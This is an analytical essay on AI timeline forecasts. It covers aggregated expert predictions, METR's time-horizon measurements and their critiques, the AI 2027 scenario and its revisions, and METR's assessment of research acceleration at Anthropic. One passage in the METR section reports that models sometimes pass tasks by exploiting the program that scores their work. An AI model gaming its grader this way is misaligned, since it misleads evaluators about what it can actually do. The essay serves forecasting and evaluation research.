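Other headlines about the Singularity rely on the number of predictions rather than a trend. The research company AIMultiple has updated one article on the subject since 2017. AIMultiple's *When will singularity happen?*, the 2024 edition, advertised 1,700 expert opinions. Dilmegani, in *When Will AGI/Singularity Happen?*, had 8,590 predictions by May 2025, and Dilmegani, in *AGI/Singularity*, reached 10,000 in November 2026. The latest total combines:

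- 11 surveys with more than 6,000 participants
- 3,900 forecasts from the prediction sites Manifold, Kalshi and Metaculus
- forecasts by 18 prominent individuals

Dilmegani describes the survey participants as AI researchers and experts, but they probably include members of the public. The 2025 edition covered ten surveys with 5,288 participants. The new edition adds a LEAP survey of 205 experts, 52 superforecasters and 601 members of the public. If the other ten surveys are unchanged, the total exceeds 6,000 only if the members of the public are counted.

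These people also answered different questions. Some surveys asked when machines would do every task better than workers, and others asked about 90% or 99% of paid tasks. Manifold's forecasters gave 2034 for an AI passing a demanding Turing test, while Kalshi's gave OpenAI a 45% chance of achieving AGI by 2030. AIMultiple's chart presents results like these as the expected year of "the singularity".

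The individual forecasts have similar problems. AIMultiple lists Kurzweil under 2045, which is his date for the Singularity, not for human-level AI. It lists Patrick Winston, a former director of MIT's AI laboratory, under 2040. A reader of the earlier edition pointed out that Winston had been joking about people who always say "20 years". AIMultiple admitted it should have read the source more carefully, but Winston was still on the list in November 2026.

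AIMultiple draws its chart from a weighted average of each year's predictions within each category. An average can't include people who answer "never", as 21% did in one 2019 survey. A forecast of a 45% chance by 2030 also lacks a single date, so including it requires an assumption about the remaining 55%.

The headline figure of 10,000 predictions makes the conclusion look better supported than it is. Dilmegani says AGI will arrive between the late 2020s and early 2030s, yet reports that most of the surveys give a 50% chance of AGI between 2047 and 2061. Survey participants made more than half of the predictions.

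Live Science's *AGI could now arrive as early as 2026*, based on the 2025 edition, described about 8,600 predictions as expert opinions, though about 3,300 of them didn't come from the surveys. It also reported that the researchers surveyed in 2023 expected AGI "by 2040 at the latest". AIMultiple now gives that survey's result as a 50% chance of AGI by 2047, which leaves an equal chance that it comes later or never.

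Even with one clear definition, ten thousand predictions would add little to a few hundred. Forecasters follow the same news and read one another's predictions, and some answer several of the questions, so their errors tend to point the same way. If the errors have standard deviation σ and any two of them have correlation ρ, the error of an average of n predictions has variance:

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

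Only the second term shrinks as n grows. For example, if the errors have a standard deviation of 20 years and a correlation of 0.25, the error of the average has a standard deviation of 10.1 years with 100 predictions and 10.0 years with 10,000. If the errors were independent, 10,000 predictions would reduce that standard deviation to about ten weeks.

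## METR's time horizons: extrapolating the length of tasks AI can complete

The company Translated measured AI by timing the people who correct its work. METR, a nonprofit, times people doing the same tasks as the AI. It then estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and it has grown faster since the paper was published.

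The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, has called METR's test the best one available for extrapolating to very capable AI. Nathan Witkin quotes this praise in *Against the METR graph* but thinks the graph shows almost nothing about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. Most attempts to overturn the trend in METR's data have failed. It is harder to tell how far the trend applies to work unlike METR's tasks, most of which are programming jobs that a computer can mark.

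### From human working time to a horizon

Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, nearly all from three collections.

| Collection | Tasks | Time a skilled person needs |
|---|---|---|
| SWAA, single steps in software work | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds |
| HCAST, varied software tasks | 97 | 1 minute to 30 hours |
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research engineering | 7 | 8 hours |

One three-second task is to pick the shell script out of four files. Another task, which takes just under an hour, is to work out rules from examples and write a program that uses them to convert data from one format to another. One eight-hour task is to make a program for testing financial trades run 30 times faster.

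METR recruited professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and recorded more than 800 of their attempts at the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean (an average on a logarithmic scale) of the times taken by the people who succeeded. METR had no human times for 21 tasks, so its researchers estimated them. Each model then tried each task about eight times, and METR marked every attempt as a success or a failure.

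Next, METR fits a logistic curve to each model's results:

p = σ(β × (ln h − ln t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the task's length in human time, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is 50%. For an 80% chance of success, the expression inside σ has to equal ln 4, so the 80% horizon is h × 4^(−1/β). Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. If the ratio is five, β is about 0.86, and a model with a 50% horizon of one hour has these chances:

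| Length of task | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 12 minutes | 80% |
| 30 minutes | 64% |
| 1 hour | 50% |
| 2 hours | 36% |
| 4 hours | 23% |
| 8 hours | 14% |

A one-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person an hour, not to how long the model works. It also doesn't mean that the model can do anything a person can do in an hour, since it fails a fifth of the 12-minute tasks. The same curve puts its 95% horizon at about two minutes, although METR says it has too little data to measure such high success rates with confidence.

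METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line. The first version of this analysis gave a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizon doubled at almost the same rate, every 204 days.

METR trusts the slope of this line more than any single model's horizon. If METR's hour-long tasks are unusually easy for AI, every model's horizon will be too high by a similar factor, which moves the whole line up without changing its slope.

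### From two seconds to more than sixteen hours

The 2025 paper gave OpenAI's GPT-2 a horizon of 2 seconds and its o3 a horizon of 110 minutes. It also noted that o3 was above the long-run trend, which might mean that progress had sped up in 2024. The next table adds later models, using rounded values from Lee (2026), *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*. The last column gives the average doubling time since the model in the row above.

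| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds | – |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | 7.1 months |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 6.3 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 3.7 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 3.0 months |

In January 2026 METR enlarged its set of tasks and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of its 33 models. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that most of the new values were within the old margins of error. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, for example, rose to 5 hours 20 minutes from the 4 hours 50 minutes given in AXRP's *47* (2026), an interview with METR's David Rein. The doubling time depended much more on the trend line's start date. It was 196 days for the whole series, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024.

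The LessWrong post *METR time horizons now 10x year* put growth in the revised data at tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months, compared with about threefold a year before 2024. It predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of compute spending and could no longer grow so quickly.

In May 2026 METR estimated the horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. It gave only a lower bound because it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it used. If horizons had kept doubling every 207 days from o3's level at its release in April 2025, the figure would have been just under 7 hours.

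On 20 November, METR published a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an *MIT Technology Review* article, reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially, while models remained weaker at tasks that need judgement.

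### When the trend reaches a month of work

Kwa and colleagues extrapolated to a horizon of one working month, or about 167 hours. They chose a month partly because new employees take about that long to learn enough about a company to start being useful. An AI with a one-month horizon might be able to pick up the same background knowledge. Their central estimate for such an AI was mid-2029. If the faster trend of 2024 and 2025 continued, they said, it would probably arrive by the end of 2027 and might come as early as late 2026.

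The formula for constant doubling times gives newer dates. Going from 16 hours to 167 hours takes 3.4 doublings. Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was only 3 hours 6 minutes, so reaching 167 hours from there takes 5.8 doublings. The table uses May 2026 as its starting date.

| Starting point | If doublings take 3.6 months | If doublings take 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon of 16 hours | May 2027 | April 2028 |
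| 80% horizon of 3.1 hours | January 2028 | September 2029 |

The dates span 28 months, although they all come from one model's results and the same threshold. Requiring a higher success rate would push them later. If the logistic curve holds at high success rates, a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours has a 95% horizon of about half an hour. The 95% horizon would then reach a month in late 2028 at the fast pace and in early 2031 at the slow one.

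These dates are for software tasks. Kwa and colleagues distinguished a one-month horizon from a "one-month AGI", which would outperform most knowledge workers given a month for any task. They couldn't rule out that even the narrower system would transform society. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), its announcement of the study, METR said models of the time couldn't reliably handle fairly low-skilled computer work such as remote executive assistance.

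Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* argued in May 2025 that many people had wrongly taken the study as confirmation that AGI would arrive within five years. In its view, the study offered little evidence about AGI, except against the most aggressive forecasts. The study is still weak evidence about AGI, but it counts less against aggressive forecasts now that time horizons have grown much faster than the original trend.

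### Too few long tasks

To estimate a model's time horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it can't, and by early 2026 it was running out of hard ones. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledged that the tasks behind the original calculation mostly took people eight hours or less. METR's best estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon was 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. Rein wrote that METR really means it when it calls the measurement extremely noisy.

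If horizons double every 3.6 months from February 2026, a horizon at the top of that interval, 66 hours, would reach a working month in less than five months, while one at the bottom, 5 hours, would take more than eighteen. The uncertainty also made it hard to tell whether the latest acceleration was real, as Lee points out. The longer tasks that METR added in November address this problem, but they are the hardest to time, since a single attempt can take an expert days.

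The human times are uncertain too. In the original study, only 286 of the 558 attempts at the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks succeeded, and METR calculated the task lengths from those successes. People who would have needed a long time may have given up, which would make the tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons with these uncertainties included and found that accounting for failed attempts raised them by 28–47%. A consistent error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

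The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis, which supports METR's claim that the slope is more reliable than the individual horizons. A 2.3-fold change in the horizons is only 1.2 doublings, so it would move the date for a one-month horizon by about four months at the fast pace or eight at the slow one.

ErnestScribbler couldn't test one possible bias with the published data. If METR gave its longest tasks to its best people, those people would have finished sooner than ordinary professionals. METR would then have underestimated how long these tasks take, so recent models would seem less capable than they are, and the real trend would be steeper than METR's.

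### Whose time counts

A bigger uncertainty is which people to compare AI with. METR tested models on a few problems from its own code and found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix them as the code's maintainers did. The models did about as well as METR would expect from the contractors' times, and worse than it would expect from the maintainers' times. At those ratios, a task that takes a contractor 16 hours might take a maintainer roughly one to three hours.

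Companies usually assign work to people who know it well. If a forecaster wants an AI that can do a month of an insider's work, the threshold is 5 to 18 times higher in contractor time. That adds 8 to 15 months at the fast pace and 16 to 29 months at the slow one. METR accepts the point and says a horizon is always relative to the people, their background knowledge and the kind of task.

The choice of people who supply the task lengths can also distort the slope. METR repeated its analysis on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems whose lengths engineers had estimated rather than timed. The doubling time was about 70 days, roughly half what METR's own tasks gave for 2024. METR's explanation is that the engineers most underestimated how long the easiest problems take, which made the weaker models' horizons too short and later progress look faster than it was.

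### The units and the curve

In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Gary Marcus praises the care METR took over its tasks but considers human time a flawed measure of their difficulty. One of METR's programming tasks, for example, is to match payments across time zones and currencies. People took an average of 23 hours and 37 minutes, partly because the specification is 3,000 words long and full of special cases. A task can take someone a day because it needs a deep insight or because it has hundreds of easy steps, and an AI may find one of these much easier than the other.

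The time a task takes humans still predicts AI success well on average. In the original study, it accounted for about 83% of the variation in success rates. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested whether the relationship is as regular as METR's formula assumes. Using data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, they estimated each task's difficulty for AI from which systems solved it. Difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time over most of the range, but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks therefore adds much less difficulty than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, even though both are tenfold increases.

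This means equal distances on METR's graph aren't always equal amounts of progress. But it doesn't explain the recent acceleration. Between the releases of GPT-4 and o1, models crossed most of the easy stretch, and the horizon doubled about every six months. They have improved faster since then, in the harder range.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues more generally that AI capability has no scale on which one unit always means the same amount of improvement, as a degree Celsius does for temperature. We would need such a scale to say that AI is improving exponentially or hitting a wall. If he is right, the trend line still predicts the length of METR's tasks that models will complete half the time, but it doesn't show that intelligence is growing exponentially.

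The shape of the trend is also uncertain. In a 2026 re-analysis, Jonas Moss found that several curves fit the data. The shrinking doubling times from GPT-2 to Claude Opus 4.6 could reflect a single change of pace in 2024, after which growth was exponential again, or the start of a curve like von Foerster's, in which every doubling is shorter than the last. If the horizon starts at 16 hours in May 2026, the first doubling takes 3.6 months, and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon would reach a working month in about 11 months. With a constant 3.6-month doubling time, it would take about 12, so a year of data would barely distinguish the two curves. But the accelerating curve would become infinite in May 2029, while the exponential would have doubled ten times by then, to roughly 16,400 hours, or about eight years of full-time work.

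Kwa and colleagues note that an AGI could technically have an infinite time horizon if it could do tasks of any length, so an infinite horizon would be less strange than an infinite population.

METR's choices also affect recent values. In March 2026 it corrected its statistical model, which lowered recent horizons by up to 20%, or about a third of a doubling. Cheating is harder to deal with. A model sometimes passes a task by exploiting the program that scores its work, and METR has to decide whether to count that attempt as a success, count it as a failure or exclude it. Its June 2026 results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended on this decision, and METR said they weren't robust. The problem is worst for the most capable models, because they have completed few long tasks, so a handful of disputed attempts can change the horizon a lot.

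### Tasks that need judgement

Witkin mainly objects that METR's tasks are unrealistic, and METR itself lists many of the same differences from real work. A computer has to be able to mark the result, so the tasks leave little room for judgement. None of them involves working with or competing against others, and few have severe consequences for a mistake or require careful use of a limited resource.

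METR scored its longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness" to see how messiness affects performance. Models did worse on messy tasks than on tidy ones of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on both. This is good evidence against the claim that progress has stopped outside tidy tasks, but weaker evidence about real jobs, because even METR's messiest tasks needed a result that a computer could grade.

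The faster trend since 2024 may also apply to fewer kinds of work than the older one. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found an acceleration on three measures, which mostly cover programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. If AI progress on other kinds of work hasn't accelerated, the seven-month doubling time may be a better guide to it than the 3.6-month one.

The November update included tests of judgement. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told *MIT Technology Review* that he welcomed the more creative tests and wasn't surprised by the results, according to Newsroom America.

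A score of zero can't show how fast models are improving, because a design that almost works counts the same as a hopeless one. MATH scores were also very low a year before they jumped. But the result matters for forecasts of automated AI research, since researchers must decide what is worth measuring. A model that could write a month's worth of code but couldn't design a useful experiment would speed up researchers without replacing them.

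### Research tasks inside OpenAI

OpenAI has published figures on the work these forecasts are about. Its *Research acceleration* (2026), an update from November, estimates how often the company's agents completed research tasks on their own. The first two rows of the table give those results. The other two show the results of applying METR's logistic formula to them, using the logarithmic midpoints of 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical task lengths.

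| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The implied 50% horizon doubled about every five months, a pace between METR's fast and slow rates. The implied 80% horizon barely moved, because by October the success rate fell more gradually as tasks got longer. The agents had improved most on long tasks and were not much more reliable on short ones. The 80% values are rough because they come from extending the curve far below two hours, the shortest task length in this range.

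The kind of task mattered as much as its length. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that agents often needed close supervision, because work that looked finished could contain mistakes that took people a lot of effort to fix.

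In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Ramez Naam argues that such data contradict the charts. He calculates that agents at OpenAI succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes, after an adjustment in their favour for ambiguous or impossible requests. At Google, the figure is about 9 minutes. Horizons estimated from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score for AI models, are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Among the models METR tested, the 80% horizon doubled with about every five points on that index. Naam also finds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predicted.

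Much of the gap may arise because the two sides count different people's time. If OpenAI's estimates refer to its own researchers, who know the work well, METR's comparison of contractors and maintainers suggests that this alone could account for a difference of 5 to 18 times. That would leave a gap of two to seven times. Naam mentions this effect but puts it at no more than tenfold. He also compares OpenAI's figure with an estimate rather than a measurement. METR's measured 80% horizon for Mythos Preview was about 12 times OpenAI's figure, although OpenAI's agents in October probably used newer models.

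Even a 33-fold gap is only five doublings, which would delay a forecast by 18 months at the fast pace and about three years at the slow one. Naam's claim about slow growth matters more, because a lower rate delays later milestones even more, but the data are less clear than he suggests. METR gives every model the same tasks, while OpenAI's researchers choose which tasks to give their agents. If they choose harder tasks as the agents improve, success rates will rise more slowly than ability. Naam also relies on the 80% horizon, while the 50% horizon implied by OpenAI's figures grew about 2.6-fold in seven months.

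Naam is right that work inside AI companies is better evidence about automated research than a set of self-contained tasks, but the companies decide what to release. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence from METR's study of how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

OpenAI's figures give dates for a one-month (167-hour) horizon that differ by about 12 years, depending on the success rate and growth rate used. If the implied 50% horizon keeps doubling every five months, it will reach 167 hours in about May 2029, close to METR's 2025 central estimate. If the implied 80% horizon keeps growing as slowly as it did between March and October, it won't reach that length until about 2041.

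## AI 2027 and its revisions

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known forecast to use METR's time horizons. Published on 3 April 2025, it is a month-by-month story about a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems take over AI research in 2027 and become superintelligent later that year. Appendices and a computer model supported the dates. The authors later moved their forecasts to around 2030, and in November 2026 moved them back to 2027.

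Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, used to work at OpenAI. In 2021 he wrote a shorter scenario in which he correctly predicted chain-of-thought reasoning and training runs costing $100 million. For AI 2027, he and his co-authors ran about 25 tabletop exercises and collected comments from over 100 people. They wrote the scenario one period at a time, asking what would follow from the previous one, and produced two endings, a "race" and a "slowdown". The early details were specific enough to check. For example, OpenBrain's model Agent-1 takes 4 × 10^27 FLOP to train, eight times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, the largest known run of mid-2025.

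### The most likely year and the median

Many readers took the title of AI 2027 as a prediction that AGI would arrive that year. In November 2025 the authors added a note saying that 2027 had been their most likely single year when they published, and that their medians were somewhat later.

A forecast's most likely year and its median year can differ by years when the forecast has a long tail of late dates. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029, and 45% later or never. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2029, when the total first passes 50%. This forecaster could honestly write a story in which AGI arrives in 2027 while giving a 70% chance that it won't exist by the end of that year.

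### How the timelines model works

The model forecasts the arrival of a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply. titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (June 2025), explains its two methods. The simpler one extends time horizons:

1. Start from an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes in early 2025 and extend it until it reaches the length that would indicate a superhuman coder. Eli Lifland set this at 10 years of work, and his fellow forecaster Nikola Jurkovic at 1.5 months.
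2. Add a few months for developers to make such a system cheap enough.
3. Shorten the total, because AI will speed up research before it can take it over.

The authors preferred their other method, "benchmarks and gaps". It estimates when AI will reach top scores on RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks that METR also uses, and then adds time for each way real work is harder, such as larger codebases and slower feedback. For both methods, a program repeatedly draws random values for the uncertain quantities, and the spread of results is the forecast.

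### Why the horizon becomes infinite

Each forecaster gave about 40% probability to a constant doubling time and another 40% to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes T₀, the total time for infinitely many doublings on the faster curve is:

T₀ × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = T₀ / (1 − 0.9) = 10 × T₀

The authors' central value for T₀ was 4.5 months, so the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, around the end of 2028. As a function of time t, with H₀ as the starting horizon, it is:

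H = H₀ × (1 − t / (10 × T₀))^−6.6

Like von Foerster's population curve, this one has a fixed end date, whatever the starting value. The table shows how long the horizon takes to reach each threshold, assuming that a working year is 2,000 hours and that AI does not speed up research.

| Start and threshold | Doublings | Constant 4.5 months | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes to 1.5 months | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
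| 15 minutes to 10 years | 16 | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 nanoseconds to 10 years | 52 | 234 months | just under 45 months |

Lifland's threshold is 80 times Jurkovic's, which delays the forecast considerably on the exponential curve but by only eight months on the accelerating one. The last row comes from an experiment that titotal credits to a Reddit user, who gave the model a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds. With that input, the full simulation still put the most likely arrival of a superhuman coder in mid-2026, with a median of 2035.

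The AI 2027 model never uses the infinite part of the curve, because it switches to another method once the horizon passes the threshold. But the date still depends on the assumption that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, which the original model treated as certain. If each doubling took 5% less time, the infinite point would move to 2032, and at 15% it would come in 2027.

### titotal's critique and the authors' replies

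titotal, a computational physicist, objected most to the lack of evidence for this particular curve. Many curves grow faster than an exponential, and the authors had not shown why doublings should shorten by a steady 10%. They had offered several arguments:

- Companies were releasing models sooner after training. titotal replied that this makes progress between releases look faster than it was, so correcting for it would flatten the curve. Lifland agreed to remove the argument.
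- For people, the step from one-month to two-month tasks seems smaller than the step from one-day to two-day tasks. titotal doubted this, especially for language models, which have far more examples of short tasks to learn from.
- Horizons had grown faster since 2024. titotal pointed out that this could be a single change of pace, or a temporary gain from training models as agents.

The starting horizon also had no margin of error, although METR's estimate had one. Lifland checked the critique for factual mistakes before titotal published it, accepted some of its points and disputed others on method. His updated June 2025 model treated the 10% as uncertain, but titotal thought most of the objections still applied.

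Later measurements were closer to AI 2027's curve than titotal expected, but they don't settle the argument. Starting from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes in March 2025, a constant 4.5-month doubling time gives 2.2 hours by May 2026, and the accelerating curve gives 2.9 hours. METR measured 3.1 hours for Mythos Preview. But a constant doubling time of just under four months would give the same value, and METR had revised its tasks in the meantime.

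### Why AI research might speed up, and what could hold it back

The third step of the model contains the scenario's main idea, recursive self-improvement. Once AI speeds up its own development, a trend measured beforehand will underestimate later progress. Suppose an automated researcher is four years away at the old pace. If AI doubles the pace and it stays there, the wait falls to two years. If the pace starts at double and then rises steadily, doubling every year, the wait falls to about 15 months.

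The loop could weaken because research gets harder as the easy improvements run out. If each step takes 20% more research than the last, but the AI it produces makes research only 10% faster, each step takes about 9% longer than the one before. If each step instead takes 10% more research and the AI makes research 20% faster, each step takes about 8% less time. In July 2026, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham of METR discussed a new economic model of whether this feedback could be strong enough for acceleration to sustain itself.

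The other obstacle is work that AI doesn't speed up. Amdahl's law, which comes from computer design, says that if a fraction p of a job becomes s times faster, the whole job becomes faster by:

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If coding takes half of a research project and AI makes the coding ten times faster, the project goes only 1.8 times as fast. Even instant coding would at most double the speed, because somebody still has to choose the experiments and wait for the results. A superhuman coder could therefore arrive without speeding up AI research much.

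Amdahl's law assumes that people keep doing the same work in the same proportions, but they may not. A researcher at Anthropic told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more of them. Faster implementation therefore changes what gets tested as well as reducing the time spent coding. But the extra experiments need chips, so a lab that was already short of computing power would gain less.

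### The dates between 2025 and late 2026

The forecasts in AI 2027 and its revisions are hard to compare because the milestone changed between them. An Automated Coder is an AI that a company would keep even if it meant losing all its human software engineers. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) has to replace the human researchers as well. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) outperforms top experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work.

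| Published | Whose forecast | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | The scenario's authors | AGI | 2027 most likely, medians later |
| December 2025 | The group's new model | Autonomous coding | 2030s |
| December 2025 | The group's new model | Superintelligence | 2034 |
| Early 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 |
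| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | SAR | 50% before 2029 |
| August 2026 | Lifland | SAR | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | All the update's authors | SAR | Likely in 2027 |
| November 2026 | All the update's authors | TED-AI | 35–65% before 2028 |

The December revision drew headlines about a delayed "doom timeline". The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'* quotes Kokotajlo as saying progress was "somewhat slower than the AI 2027 scenario" and his forecast was now "around 2030". The article gives the new model's dates for coding and superintelligence but doesn't specify which milestone Kokotajlo's 2030 referred to. His median for an Automated Coder was slightly earlier than the model date the newspaper reported.

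In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, the AI Futures Project estimated that progress in 2025 ran at roughly 65% to 75% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, an event the scenario dates to April 2027, two years after publication, would happen between December 2027 and May 2028. That delay of eight to thirteen months is small compared with the gaps between most forecasters' dates.

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) then moved the dates earlier. METR had published a faster trend, and the new models followed it. Kokotajlo reduced his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. After seeing what Claude Opus 4.6 could do, he also lowered the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder needed, from three years to one. If the horizon started at 1.5 hours and doubling times stayed constant, the first change would bring the date forward by 18 months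 and the second by another six. The model's dates moved less because its doubling times shorten.

By August the group had become less happy with time horizons. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that it was unclear what horizon an Automated Coder would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They preferred to extrapolate "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. They subtracted 1 from it, since an uplift of 1 means no help, and estimated how quickly the remainder doubles. For example, if uplift were 2 and an Automated Coder corresponded to 9, the remainder would have to grow from 1 to 8, which is three doublings. Coding uplift is closer to the milestone than time horizons are, but people have to estimate it. The forecast dates became only slightly earlier.

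The much larger change came on 10 November, when Lifland and colleagues wrote that all of them now thought an SAR would probably arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". Lifland's median moved about three years earlier. They said the biggest reason was an outside assessment of Anthropic published on 5 November.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, and held about 15 interviews. Most of the team concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They said they wouldn't be surprised if the real figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

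METR hadn't expected this, because it thought diminishing returns would make a large acceleration difficult without a striking increase in some other input. According to TheZvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI designed the index to compare models that took different tests. It gives every model a capability, C, and every benchmark a difficulty, D, and chooses the values that best explain the scores with an S-shaped curve:

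expected score = σ(a × (C − D))

Here σ is the same function as in METR's time horizon formula, and the parameter a sets how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model gains more points for progress on a hard test than for another correct answer on a test that every model passes. The index's growth is measured in points per year, so doubling the growth rate means gaining twice as many points each year, not that a model is twice as capable.

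On Anthropic's version, the AECI, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), so one year had brought about two years of progress at the earlier rate. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that an earlier calculation, in the documentation for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 model, had given 1.7, and that METR's figure of 1.9 is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of these models, which finished training between July and October.

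Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the confidence interval covers errors in each model's score but not uncertainty from the choice of models or the shape of the scale. When METR changed its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these versions fitted the data about equally well. As with time horizons, equal distances on the index may not represent equal amounts of progress, so part of the acceleration could come from the scale.

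METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but that other causes probably mattered a great deal in late 2025. One employee thought hiring was probably the biggest factor, and Anthropic's staff had no agreed view of AI's share. People still directed the work, and AI could not yet make very important contributions to model training on its own, although researchers described "signs of life".

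Surveys of employees gave much higher estimates. In informal polls on Slack, Anthropic's staff said its best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR considered this very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey, citing its small sample and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions. In METR's 2025 trial (abstract quoted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*), experienced programmers thought AI had cut their working time by 20%, when it had increased it by 19%. Models have improved greatly since then, but people may be no better at judging their own speed.

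Under Amdahl's law, even an accurate 12-fold figure would be compatible with a twofold acceleration if the work that AI speeds up originally took about 55% of the time. The law also explains why Lifland and colleagues say a 1.7-fold acceleration of overall progress is a much bigger deal than employees becoming 1.7 times as productive. If AI helps with only half the work, it has to make that half almost six times as fast to make the whole 1.7 times as fast.

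### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR says the public therefore has to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted this drawback. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that revealing what drove the speed-up would expose commercial secrets and show other companies how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis.

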